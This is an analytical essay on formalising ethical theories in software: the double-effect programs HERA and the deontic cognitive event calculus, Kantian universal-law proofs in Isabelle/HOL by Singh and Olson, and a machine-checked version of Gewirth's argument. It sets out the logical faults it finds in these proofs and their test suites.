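Philosophers have long worried about this. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) discusses the objection that an agent's means include only what is strictly necessary for the goal, under the narrowest description, which would make the doctrine "limitlessly permissive". Another of HERA's examples illustrates the problem. A boat is sinking under too much weight, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the heaviest man overboard. HERA permits this, because he would have drowned anyway. But HERA still permits throwing him overboard if we change the model so that he would have survived the sinking. Removing his weight is enough to keep the boat afloat, so the program treats his death as a side effect.

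The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a related difficulty, that people may be more inclined to call a harm a side effect when they already think the action is permissible. A programmer who is sure that the house should evacuate has a reason to reclassify the cost of electricity as a side effect, and one who disapproves of lying has no reason to do the same in the case of Mr Smith. The doctrine then gives the verdicts that the programmer had already reached.

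The formalisation is more likely to be at fault. Traditional statements of the doctrine concern morally grave harms, such as a death, whereas HERA treats anything with a utility below zero as a harm that must never be a means. Few defenders of the doctrine would object to using a little electricity to save a life. Ignoring small negative utilities would let the house evacuate its occupants, but it would also permit the lie to Mr Smith, which has the same utility of −1. The program needs to represent the kind of harm as well as its severity.

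But-for causation also has the odd result that condition 4 allows the house to use two lamps but not one. Suppose the hall has two lamps, each bright enough to light the way out. If the house switches on both, people could still see if either one were off, so neither lamp is a but-for cause of their safety. Lindner and colleagues mention the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's more elaborate definitions of causation but consider them unnecessary for their examples.

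Some cases raise doubts about the doctrine itself. Imagine an alarm so loud that it hurts, where the pain is what wakes a heavy sleeper. The pain is then a means of saving the sleeper, and nobody can make it a mere side effect. Someone who thinks that bad means are never allowed would have to leave the alarm off. The philosopher Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine is less strict and requires only a stronger justification for direct harm than for indirect harm. Saving the sleeper's life is surely justification enough.

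Another response is to choose a different principle for fires. *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (Bentzen, 2016) proposed that most civilian robots should follow a Pareto principle, which favours improving things for most people without making anyone worse off, and that robots in disasters might need "less strict" principles such as double effect. In this fire, however, double effect is the stricter of the two. HERA's Pareto principle permits the evacuation, though it also permits doing nothing. HERA's utilitarian principle requires the evacuation because its score of 9 is higher than that of any other option. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot whose principles disagree could hesitate and ask a human, which would at least wake someone during a fire at night.

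The problem with condition 4 had a precedent in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018), where the house can switch on a video game to keep a child quiet. The game is assumed to be slightly bad for the child, so the doctrine forbids using it as a means to quiet. That verdict looks reasonable, and nothing about it suggests that the same condition would stop an evacuation.

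### A second formalisation

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) formalised the doctrine in the deontic cognitive event calculus, the Rensselaer group's logic of belief, intention and obligation. Their conditions resemble HERA's, except that the action must not be forbidden and its net benefit must exceed a threshold that the designer sets. They also think the agent should wish it did not have to act, but they left this condition out of the program because it was too hard to formalise.

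They also test for means differently. The program deletes every formula that mentions anything named in the bad effect, then checks whether it can still derive the good effect. In the trolley case, the bad effect of throwing the switch is that a bystander dies. Without the formulas about the bystander, the program can still derive that the trolley misses the others, so the death is a side effect. If someone instead pushes the bystander in front of the trolley, the program can't derive this without those formulas, so the death counts as a means. In simulations, the program permitted the switch and rejected the push, which agrees with people's judgements in a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues. This is some evidence for the doctrine, but only in cases where people die.

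In the smart home case, the test's verdict depends on how the bad effect is worded. If the bad effect is "the lights use power", the program deletes every formula about the lights, including the one linking them to people being able to see. It can then no longer derive that anyone gets out, so the power use counts as a means even after Dennis and Fisher's repair. If the bad effect is "the electricity bill rises", the formulas about the lights remain and the higher bill counts as a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and acknowledge that it becomes less intuitive when two events involve the same object.

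Both formalisations depend on what the machine intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do it, so its action violates the doctrine even though the other car's identical action does not. Nobody can therefore verify that a system follows the doctrine without being able to inspect its intentions. A machine could report its own intentions, but then the verification would rely on its honesty.

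### Approval and required scenarios

Some designers argue that an explicit ethical program needs no further verification once stakeholders such as its users have approved its values. Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as a counterexample. A household could read the whole model and find nothing wrong with its statements that using lights is slightly bad, that safety matters far more, and that one should not use bad means for good ends. They would discover the refusal to evacuate only by working out what these statements imply together. Even the researchers who built the system missed it, because they "had not fully grasped the conditions" of the doctrine.

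Dennis and Fisher point out that designers cannot always avoid this problem by questioning the household more carefully, since a system may learn its users' values after it has been installed. Instead of approving the program's numbers, the household could approve its decisions, by looking at what the house would do in a fire at night. The counterexample is not an objection to this kind of approval, but it leaves open whose approval matters. Dennis and colleagues ask whom designers leave out when they consult stakeholders, and under what circumstances society's values should override those of the users. A landlord, for example, might approve a saving on electricity that puts tenants at risk.

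Dennis and Fisher propose checking that the program follows its ethical theory and that its rules give the right verdict in specific scenarios, the same two classes of property as in the aircraft example. The smart home could pass every check against its theory because it followed the doctrine exactly. It fails the scenario check that the house always evacuates its occupants in a fire, regardless of the time of day or what else is happening. Drechsler and Plump describe a similar role for verification, writing that it makes ethical debate "testable, not unnecessary".

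A required scenario is useful because people are often more certain of the verdict than of any theory. It also lets a model checker help with validation, by searching for a fire in which the house does not evacuate its occupants. In 2021, Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever a Juno agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. The proof covered every combination and sequence of the circumstances in the model, both for a utilitarian agent and for one based on Kant's rule against using people merely as means.

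The property they proved concerns only an attempt to evacuate. In the 2024 model, a house that ordered everyone out but left the lights off would satisfy it, even though nobody could leave in the dark. A better requirement would add that the house turns on the lights if it is dark.

One scenario is also too few, because a designer can satisfy it with a change that causes a problem in another. Moving the cost of electricity saves the people in the fire, but the same change to the other model lets the robot deceive Mr Smith. A designer who also required the robot to tell him the truth would notice this and have to explain why a false belief counts as a harm in itself when a lit hallway doesn't.

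## Kant's universal law in a theorem prover

HERA could forbid the robot's lie to Mr Smith only because a programmer had entered Mr Smith's false belief as a harm. The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant objected to lying on different grounds. Under his Formula of Universal Law, people should act only on principles that they could also will as laws for everyone. Someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay it breaks this rule, because if everyone who needed money did the same, lenders would stop lending.

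The formula attracts programmers because it doesn't list duties. If a computer could derive duties from it using only ordinary facts, nobody would have to write moral verdicts into the premises, as people did when they ranked outcomes for the hospital robots.

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) used about 100 lines of Isabelle/HOL code to add the formula of universal law as an axiom to DDL, the logic of conditional obligation. Singh argues that Kant's theory is easier to automate than its main rivals because applying it depends on the structure of a principle and requires few facts about consequences. Singh also claims that the program is faithful to the philosophical literature. Of the four questions, this claim addresses whether the formulas express the intended theory. Singh does not argue that the theory is right.

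### Maxims and their universalisation

Kant judged maxims, the principles people act on. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Singh writes a maxim as a triple (C, A, G), read as "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". An example is "When short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan to get some easy money." Four definitions connect maxims to prohibition. In them, s is a person and a world is a possible situation.

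1. Willing: s wills the maxim if C → A(s) is true at every world. Whenever the circumstances hold, s does the act.
2. Effectiveness: the maxim is effective for s if, at every world, G holds exactly when s wills the maxim.
3. Universalisability: the maxim is not universalisable for s if the following conditional is true: if everyone wills the maxim, then it is not effective for s.
4. Formula of Universal Law: if a maxim is well-formed and not universalisable for s, then it is prohibited for s.

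The condition "well-formed" is meant to exclude empty principles, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast."

These definitions simplify a good deal. Since C → A(s) is true whenever C is false, a person who could never be short of cash counts as willing the maxim of false promising. *Formalizing Kant's Rules* (2020) avoids such statements by treating a Kantian rule as a conditional imperative, which prescribes or permits some acts given others and is neither true nor false. Singh's definition of effectiveness also leaves out causation, because it requires only that the willing and the goal occur together.

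The third definition follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's practical-contradiction reading of Kant, on which a maxim fails if universal adoption would defeat its own goal. On an older reading, a maxim fails if the act becomes impossible once everyone does it. False promising fails that test because the practice of promising would die out. But the older reading can't condemn a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep, because killing would still be possible if every mother did this. Korsgaard's reading can, because the mother has to be alive to sleep, and in a world where all mothers kill noisy children, her own mother might have killed her as a baby.

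Singh chose this reading because it covers both cases, and calls it canonical. Olson (2026) also adopts it in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* but reports that philosophers still disagree. Some prefer a teleological reading, in which the contradiction is with purposes that all rational beings are assumed to have.

### Lying, joking and the murderer at the door

Singh tested the system on two old controversies. Kant's critics complain that a ban on lies would also ban jokes. Korsgaard replies that a lie works only if somebody believes it, whereas a joke can amuse people who don't. Singh therefore defines a lie as a maxim of knowingly uttering a falsehood for a goal that requires someone to believe it, and a joke as the same act for a goal that does not. Singh also assumes that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. Universal lying then defeats the liar's goal, while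 a joker can still succeed when everyone jokes.

In the other controversy, a murderer called Bill asks whether his intended victim, Sara, is at home. If everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing them, so the formula seems to require you to tell Bill the truth. Korsgaard answers that Bill has to hide his intentions, so he must suppose that you don't know who he is. You would be lying to a liar, and such lies would still work if everyone told them. She accepts that the argument fails for a murderer who announces his plans, and thinks you should refuse to answer him.

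Isabelle proved that lying is prohibited and that joking and lying to the murderer are permissible. It can also list the facts that each proof uses, which Singh presents as a way for people to inspect the system's judgements. The lists for these three proofs are revealing:

| Verdict | Used in the proof | Supplied but not used |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is prohibited | The maxim is well-formed; its circumstances hold at every world; the Formula of Universal Law | The maxim is a lie; nobody believes a falsehood that everyone utters |
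| Joking is permissible | The maxim is well-formed; it is a joke | The circumstances hold at every world; nobody believes a falsehood that everyone utters |
| Lying to the murderer is permissible | The murderer's own maxim is well-formed; he is at the door | Your maxim is well-formed; Sara is safe only if he believes you; people don't believe those they think are lying; people notice when everyone adopts a maxim |

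The proof about the murderer reaches Korsgaard's conclusion but uses none of the assumptions about belief that make up her argument. Singh notes this in a comment in the code, explaining that the assumptions are too weak to generate a prohibition. But failing to prove that something is prohibited does not prove that it is permitted. Singh's version of the Formula of Universal Law yields only prohibitions, and neither proof of permissibility cites it.

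The proof about lying has a worse problem, because it never uses the assumption that the maxim is a lie. The same steps would prohibit any well-formed maxim whose circumstances hold at every world, including one about telling the truth. The theorem about joking includes every assumption these steps need, so joking would be both permissible and prohibited.

### A test that every maxim fails

The cause is probably the printed definition of "well-formed". A maxim is well-formed for s if, at every world, both of these are true:

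¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A(s))

An "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. Take the maxim "When it rains, I will carry an umbrella to keep dry." Read literally, the definition makes this well-formed only if it rains at every possible world and I never carry an umbrella or keep dry at any of them. The rest follows quickly for any person s:

1. C → A(s) is false at every world. This is part of being well-formed.
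2. So s does not will the maxim, because willing it requires C → A(s) to be true at every world.
3. So it is false that everyone wills the maxim.
4. So the conditional "if everyone wills the maxim, then it is not effective for s" is true, because its first part is false.
5. So the maxim is not universalisable for s, by definition.
6. So the maxim is prohibited for s, by the Formula of Universal Law.

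The argument doesn't depend on rain or umbrellas, so every well-formed maxim is prohibited. Line 4 is vacuously true, just as "every patient over 150 years old has had lunch" is true of a hospital with no such patients. The umbrella maxim is even effective by Singh's definition, since s never wills it and never keeps dry.

In prose, Singh says that the circumstances must not "contain" the act and goal, which suggests a weaker condition, that C → A(s) may be true at some worlds but not at every world. This is surely closer to what Singh meant, but it doesn't solve the problem. Willing was defined as C → A(s) being true at every world, so a maxim would be well-formed only if s does not will it, and the argument continues from line 2 as before.

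The test works only if willing is also judged at each world separately. Suppose there are two worlds and it rains in both. In one, everyone carries an umbrella and keeps dry, while in the other nobody does and everyone gets wet. The umbrella maxim is now well-formed, and it succeeds in the world where everyone wills it, so it is universalisable and the axiom does not prohibit it.

The article's code extracts judge willing at each world, but they also attach well-formedness to particular worlds and require it at every one, which suggests the literal reading. The proof about lying is stronger evidence for that reading. It uses no fact about lying to conclude that the maxim is not universalisable, and the umbrella example shows that this inference would be invalid if the definitions had both repairs. Isabelle accepted the inference, so the program cannot have used definitions with both repairs.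 Singh has published the code, so anyone can confirm the fault by deleting the assumption that the maxim is a lie and rerunning the proof.

The literal reading may also explain how Isabelle proved joking permissible without the Formula of Universal Law. If no goal is achieved at any world, then "if the goal is achieved, someone believes the falsehood" is vacuously true of every maxim. If the program uses that conditional to express "the goal requires belief", every well-formed maxim of uttering a falsehood counts as a lie and none counts as a joke. The assumption that a maxim is both well-formed and a joke would then be contradictory, and Isabelle could derive anything from it, including that joking is permissible.

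### Why the consistency check passed

Singh added the condition about well-formed maxims because the Formula of Universal Law led to contradictions without it. Singh offers this discovery as an example of how automated ethics can help philosophers. With the condition in place, the model finder Nitpick found a model with one world and two people in which all the axioms hold, so the system was consistent.

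A rule against everything can be consistent, even though nobody can avoid both doing something and not doing it. On the literal reading, an act and its omission can't both belong to well-formed maxims, since one of the two happens at every world. The axiom prohibits only acts that the person never performs at any world, so its prohibitions don't conflict. A consistency check shows that the axioms can all be true together, but not that any of them ever applies to a case that anyone cares about.

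The model also has only one world. In a one-world model, "not at every world" and "at no world" mean the same thing, so Nitpick's model could not have distinguished the literal reading from the weaker one.

In another experiment, Singh used Nitpick to check whether the formula already follows from DDL. It doesn't, and Nitpick's counterexample is a small example of the fault. It has one world and one person. The circumstances of the maxim hold, but the person does not act and the goal is not achieved. Nobody wills the maxim, so it fails the universalisability test vacuously. Nitpick's answer was correct, and only a person who looked at the maxim would have wondered why it failed.

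Two other checks would probably have exposed the problem. One is to use Nitpick to search for a well-formed maxim that passes the universalisability test; on the literal reading, it could not find one. The other is to remove each assumption in turn and see whether the proof still works.

### Eight tests of fidelity

Singh wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, based on moral intuition and the philosophical literature, and ran them on three systems. The control was DDL with nothing added. Another was Singh's Isabelle implementation of a formalisation that Moshe Kroy published in 1976. According to Singh, its central idea is that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. Olson considers Kroy's rule a version of the Golden Rule, and more trivial than Kant's.

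| Test | DDL | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula adds something to DDL | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Obligations apply to all people alike | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Obligations never contradict one another | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| A duty to do A and B equals a duty to do A and a duty to do B | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Acts that cannot be universalised are prohibited | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The system represents maxims | Fail | Fail | Pass |
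| It can prohibit acts that rely on a convention, such as lying | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| It can prohibit natural acts, such as murder | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Singh checked the program against these tests while writing it, so they helped shape it. The comparison with DDL is also weak, because DDL contains nothing from Kant and fails the first test by definition. The tests are not fully independent either, since Singh proves that any system that passes the fourth must pass the third.

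None of the eight tests requires the system to permit anything, which is why the suite could not detect the fault in "well-formed". A program that prohibited every maxim would pass the last two tests and the one about acts that cannot be universalised. The suite needed harmless maxims that the program had to permit, such as the one about the umbrella.

The tests also do not address the flaw that Kjos-Hanssen found in DDL, so a robot that lied despite the prohibition could acquire a duty to burn down the hospital.

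Experts also disagree about what Kant meant. Singh defines a maxim as the principle that agents understand themselves to be acting on. The dissertation *An Interpretation and Defense of the Supreme Principle of Morality* argues that recent interpreters have made maxims too psychological, and that Kant's maxims have little to do with what motivates people. If that is correct, a program could follow Korsgaard and O'Neill exactly and still misrepresent Kant. A better test of fidelity to Kant would be to have Kant scholars from rival camps each write cases that the programmer doesn't see until the program is finished.

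### Choosing the circumstances

Even with a perfect test of maxims, someone must supply the maxim. Suppose a man called John Doe adopts the maxim that he will lie for easy money if his name is John Doe. If everyone adopted it, only the few John Does would lie, and people would still trust one another. The maxim therefore passes, although it should not. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection, and Singh accepts it as a limitation of the system. To exclude the man's name as morally irrelevant, the program would need a definition of moral relevance, which the formula doesn't provide.

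Mistakes about relevance can also lead to innocent people being condemned. One example is a maxim whose circumstance is being a man, whose act is marrying a man, and whose goal is a shared life. Critics of Kant have worried that it fails the test, because if all men did this, sexual reproduction would stop. Kantians often answer that the relevant circumstance is loving a man rather than being one. The maxim then passes, but making that change requires knowing that people generally marry for love. In Singh's more alarming example, a military drone has to decide whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital, and whoever writes its maxim decides whether to mention the hospital.

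Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, try to prevent tailoring by requiring that the reasons in a plan be as general as possible while still describing the agent's actual reasoning. They imagine an ambulance driver who uses the siren to get through heavy traffic to a meeting with the boss. Few drivers are in exactly that position, so if all of them used the siren, nobody would crack down, and the plan would pass the test. But this driver would also use the siren to collect the children from day care. The driver's real reasons are that it's important to be on time and that the siren is the only way to manage it. If every driver acted on those reasons, the city would start monitoring ambulances and the plan would no longer work.

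They then require the following to be true of a driver a, with reasons C and act A:

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

Here P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ means "a can rationally believe that". So the driver must be able to rationally believe that it is possible to act for these reasons while everyone who has the same reasons acts the same way. A plan passes only if there is a possible case in which the person acts, and the driver's plan fails because there is no such case.

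The requirement of generality deals with the John Doe case if he would also lie under another name. It helps less with a machine that has a rule about people called John Doe, because the name is one of the conditions the machine acts on. Hooker and Kim avoid this problem by treating the human programmer as the agent. The programmer's reasons for including the name are then the ones that count, and an auditor would have to find out what they were.

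To avoid tailoring, Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims and keeps only the act and its purpose. But descriptions of acts can be tailored too. Olson points out that a murderer "destroys a collection of cells", and under that description the act might be permissible. Singh suggests that machine learning could find suitable maxims, and *Kantian deontology for AI* (Sanwoolu, 2025) proposes using transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, to pick out morally important facts. Either approach would move much of the moral judgement from the verified part of the system to an unverified part.

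### Rival formalisations

*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) outlines three ways to automate Kant's rule but does not work out any of them in detail. A machine could deduce actions from facts and check them for consistency, use a logic in which common-sense exceptions can override a conclusion, or revise its whole set of beliefs to keep them coherent. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, describes a program that used the second approach to represent both Kant's rule and the French writer Benjamin Constant's objection about the murderer.

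*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Bentzen and Lindner, 2018) uses another of Kant's principles, which forbids treating people merely as means. It adds the people an action affects, for good or ill, to HERA's models. A person is treated as an end if some goal of the action benefits them and no goal harms them. Everyone treated as a means must also be treated as an end.

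Bentzen and Lindner offer two definitions of treating a person as a means. Under the narrow one, a person is treated as a means if something that helps bring about the goal affects them. Under the broad one, a person is treated as a means if any direct consequence of the action affects them. The narrow definition permits diverting the runaway trolley, because the death of the person on the other track does nothing to save the five, while the broad definition forbids it. Bentzen and Lindner leave the choice between them, a central moral question, to whoever builds the model.

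Bentzen and Lindner's principle is also very demanding. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will make Celia happy. The principle forbids the gift, even though everyone benefits, because Alice's happiness isn't one of Bob's goals. Likewise, a taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings as one of their goals. Some of Kant's own examples are harder to capture. The basic principle permits Bob to let Alice drown, since he isn't using her for anything, so Bentzen and Lindner add a rule that favours actions whose goals benefit the most people. They could not represent Kant's claim that it is wrong to waste one's talents. Unlike Singh, they say they aren't aiming for a correct interpretation of Kant. These failures therefore count less against them, but they also can't cite Kant's authority to support their verdicts.

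Olson returns to the universal law and represents causation and willing explicitly. A maxim is permissible if a person can will it together with its universal version without contradiction, and impermissible otherwise, so this test can yield permissions as well as prohibitions. In the main example, Karli makes a false promise to Jan to get money for a trip. Olson's proof assumes that someone else wants travel money, that a promise gets money only if the lender believes it, and that people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. If everyone who wanted travel money made false promises, nobody would believe Karli's.

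But the last assumption is so strong that the universal law has nothing to do:

1. In acting on her maxim, Karli wills that she makes a false promise.
2. People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. So she wills that nobody believes promises.
3. A promise that nobody believes gets no money. So she wills that her promise will not get her the money.
4. In acting on her maxim, she also wills that it will. This contradicts line 3.

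Karli's own lie produces the contradiction, whatever everyone else does. By the same reasoning, even a borrower who fully intends to repay does wrong if anyone else in the world has made a false promise. Olson recognises that promising survives the occasional broken promise, and plans to add expressions such as "most" and "few" to the logic. That should help, because most promises would survive one lie but not a universal practice of lying.

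Olson's proof that Karli may not murder a rival for a job does need the universal law, because her own crime would not stop her from keeping the job, but another candidate murdering her would. A third proof concerns a maxim of never helping anyone in order to have time for leisure. Everyone depends on help to stay alive, so Karli can't will that nobody ever helps, and Olson concludes that she has a duty to help somebody. But a duty in this logic keeps the purpose of the maxim it replaces, so the proof establishes that Karli must help somebody in order to have time for leisure. That is an odd result for a logic designed to consider whether people act for the right reasons.

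## Gewirth's argument for a supreme moral principle, checked by computer

The Kantian programs take their moral principle as an axiom, so their proofs are not evidence for it. In his 1978 book *Reason and Morality*, the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to do without such an axiom by arguing that anyone who acts at all must accept a certain moral principle or contradict themselves. If he was right, we could answer the third of the four questions, whether the theory is right, with a proof.

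Gewirth called his supreme moral principle the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires people to respect their own "generic rights" and those of everyone their actions affect. These are rights to freedom and well-being, which he thought were necessary for any action. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, freedom means controlling one's behaviour by informed and unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health, food and shelter, protection from theft and broken promises, and things that expand what a person can do, such as education.

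### From a purpose to a right

The argument concerns what agents must accept from their own point of view. Even a burglar can follow it:

1. I act for a purpose, such as stealing a painting.
2. This purpose is good, in the thin sense that I think it worth achieving.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve this or any other purpose.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods, and I must have them.
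5. So other people ought not to interfere with them, which means that I have a right to them.
6. My reason for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
7. Every other agent has the same reason, so every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

The right in line 5 is what Gewirth calls a prudential right, because it rests only on the burglar's own interests. It becomes a moral right in line 7, where the burglar has to accept the same claim from the painting's owner.

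In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defends line 5 by supposing that the agent denies it. The agent must then accept that other people may interfere with the agent's freedom and well-being, and so that it is permissible for the agent not to have them. But the agent has already accepted in line 4 that "I must have" them. To avoid the contradiction, the agent has to accept the right.

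### Truth in every context

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) checked the argument in Isabelle/HOL. They combined DDL, the logic of conditional obligation, with David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I" and "here". "I am here" is true whenever anyone says it, but it isn't a necessary truth, because the speaker could have been somewhere else. Kaplan therefore evaluates sentences in a context made up of a speaker, a place, a time and a possible world. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller kept only the speaker and the world.

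A sentence is indexically valid if it is true in every context, at the world of that context, which is a weaker requirement than truth at every world. Gewirth claimed that his conclusion was necessary for each agent reasoning in the first person. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) uses indexical validity to represent this kind of necessity. The match is imperfect because the formal language has no operator for what agents hold. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Gewirth's argument shows at most that rational agents must hold that all agents have rights, but the theorem states that all agents have them.

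The proof uses these premises:

| Premise | Origin |
|---|---|
| Any purpose an agent acts on is good for that agent | Gewirth |
| Whatever an agent needs for a good purpose is also good for that agent | Gewirth |
| Every purpose requires freedom and well-being | Gewirth |
| Everyone could have freedom and well-being, and everyone could lack them | Needed because DDL excludes obligations to do what is impossible or unavoidable |
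| Whoever is an agent in one context is an agent in every context | Added |
| Anything possible ought to be the case, given that it is good for someone in every context | Added |
| If something ought to be the case, it ought to be that it can be the case | Added |
| Someone interferes with something exactly when it can no longer happen | Added |

The formalization defines a right to something as an obligation that nobody interfere with one's having it. The proof first establishes that freedom and well-being are good for the agent in every context, then that the agent ought to have them, then that it ought to be possible for the agent to have them. The last premise then implies that nobody ought to interfere. The 2018 theorem was that each agent can truly say "I have a right to freedom and well-being". In April 2019, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a stronger theorem, that each agent can truly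 say that every agent has this right. Isabelle checks the proof in under a second.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report that the provers helped them find and fix "(minor) issues" in Gewirth's argument. These were missing premises about goodness, interference and what ought to be possible. Some of the added premises are questionable. For example, the one about interference implies that if a landslide traps a hiker, somebody is interfering with the hiker's freedom.

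### A premise that makes everything obligatory

The added premise about goodness causes a much larger problem. In symbols, it is:

◇P → O(P / □Good(a, P))

Here ◇P means that P is possible, □ means "in every context", and a is any individual. In the current version of the proof document, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, call this the weakest premise they could find, since it seems to create obligations only from things that are good for someone in every context. But it has the following consequence:

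1. Let P be anything possible. By the premise, O(P / □Good(a, P)).
2. In DDL, O(A/B) is true only if A and B can be true together. So □Good(a, P) is true in at least one situation.
3. Whether P is good for a in every context doesn't vary from one situation to another. So □Good(a, P) is true in all situations.
4. So P is good for a, and P ought to be the case without any further condition.

Everything possible is therefore good for everyone and ought to happen. Since everyone could lack freedom and well-being, everyone ought to lack them. The premises also imply that somebody ought to interfere with each person's freedom, and that everyone has a right to anything they could either have or lack, such as a yacht. Nitpick still found the premises consistent, because DDL allows conflicting obligations.

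The published proof depends on this fault. To show that something is good for the agent, it cites the added premise, the possibility of freedom and well-being, and the rule in line 2. It never uses the assumption that the agent acts for a purpose, so it would also establish the same right for an individual that never acts. Singh's proof about lying had a similar defect.

A small change repairs the premise by moving the condition outside the obligation:

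(◇P ∧ □Good(a, P)) → O(P/⊤)

This yields an obligation only if P really is good for a in every context. The theorem still follows by the route Gewirth intended. Someone who acts for a purpose is an agent in every context, so in every context they have a purpose that is good for them and requires freedom and well-being. Freedom and well-being are therefore good for them in every context, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

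The repair doesn't remove the flaw in DDL itself. The proof document assumes all four of the conditions that Kjos-Hanssen used to derive absurd duties from a broken obligation. One such duty is that a kidnapper who takes away a woman's freedom ought to break her leg. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller nevertheless describe their combined logic as "immune to known paradoxes", including those about broken obligations.

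### Validity and soundness

An argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Isabelle can establish validity but not soundness. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller write that their aim is "not to defend or assess" Gewirth's work against other approaches. With the repaired premise, anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise or definition. This is useful because people disagree even about what the argument is. One defender, in *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, complains that critics as able as Alasdair MacIntyre and Bernard Williams misrepresented it.

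The main objection concerns line 5 of Gewirth's argument. Suppose two castaways have enough water for one. Each needs it to survive, so each can say "I must have the water". But it does not seem to follow that either has to say "The other castaway ought to let me have it". A person's need gives them a reason to act, but other people may not share that reason.

In the formal proof, this step occurs in the premise about goodness. Only one other premise mentions obligation, the one about what ought to be possible, and it only lets us derive one obligation from another. DDL can't supply the first obligation either, because all five of its conditions hold even if nothing is obligatory. The premise about goodness goes from what is good for a particular person to an "ought" that isn't tied to any particular person, so the burglar's good becomes something that ought to be the case.

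The premise also applies to every individual, so each speaker must accept obligations based on what is good for other people. An egoist would accept the premise only as applied to their own good. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller emphasise that the final step, from "I" to everyone, is purely logical, as Gewirth required. It is, but only because the premise already treats everyone alike. According to a critique with the same main title as Gewirth's book, *Reason and Morality*, his own step from "I" to everyone relies on a controversial view of reasons for action. The same controversy applies to this premise.

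The philosopher Martin Golding raised a version of the objection against Gewirth. Golding could make no sense of a right based only on prudence, and thought that an amoralist, who never uses words like "rights", could avoid the contradiction by neither claiming nor denying a right. Gewirth answered that even an amoralist whose life is in danger, and who knows the one way to escape, has to accept "I ought to do this". He argued that the amoralist must then accept "I ought to be free to do this", and therefore "Other people ought not to stop me". The step to "I ought to be free to do this" closely resembles the added premise about what ought to be possible, so that premise has some basis in Gewirth's text.

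The third step remains doubtful because it is unclear whose interests the "ought" refers to. If it refers to the amoralist's interests, "Other people ought not to stop me" means only that being stopped would be bad for the amoralist. Other people can agree with that and stop the amoralist anyway. If it refers to other people's interests, the sentence may be false, and the amoralist can deny it without contradiction.

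Beyleveld, in *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, defends Gewirth's method rather than the individual steps of his argument. On this account, understanding oneself as an agent strictly requires accepting the principle. Beyleveld is responding to David Enoch, who criticises attempts to base morality on what it is to be an agent. If a commitment followed from being an agent, no agent could consistently reject it. But someone still has to show that respect for other people's rights is such a commitment, and Beyleveld says the chapter does not try to defend Gewirth's argument that it is.

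### Can "ought" follow from "is"?

This dispute rests on Hume's Law, David Hume's principle that no moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises alone. Gewirth hoped to avoid the problem by starting from value judgements that every agent makes, rather than from neutral facts about agents.

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior devised an argument that seems to refute Hume's Law. "Tea-drinking is common in England" implies "Tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot". If the second sentence is moral, a moral sentence follows from a non-moral one. If it isn't, we can combine it with another non-moral sentence, "Tea-drinking is not common in England", and derive the moral conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

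Charles Pigden, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Barriers to Entailment* (2025), answers that the moral words in the first inference play no part in its validity. We could replace "be shot" with "be praised" and the inference would be just as valid. Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, take a more general approach, treating Hume's Law like the principle that no set of particular facts implies a universal claim. "This raven is black" stays true however many ravens we add to the world, whereas adding a white raven makes "All ravens are black" false. A sentence that stays true under all such additions can't imply one that some addition would make false. For Hume's Law, we instead change which situations count as acceptable and keep the facts the same. Prior's mixed sentence belongs to neither class, because whether it stays true under such changes depends on how much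 tea the English drink.

Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objects that Hume's Law is still false, because "A is necessary" implies "A is obligatory". This inference holds in SDL if A is true in every situation, but it fails for the operator in the Gewirth proof, because DDL requires that people be able to violate such an obligation. In DDL, "A is unavoidable" implies "A is not obligatory", so facts can rule out obligations but can't create them.

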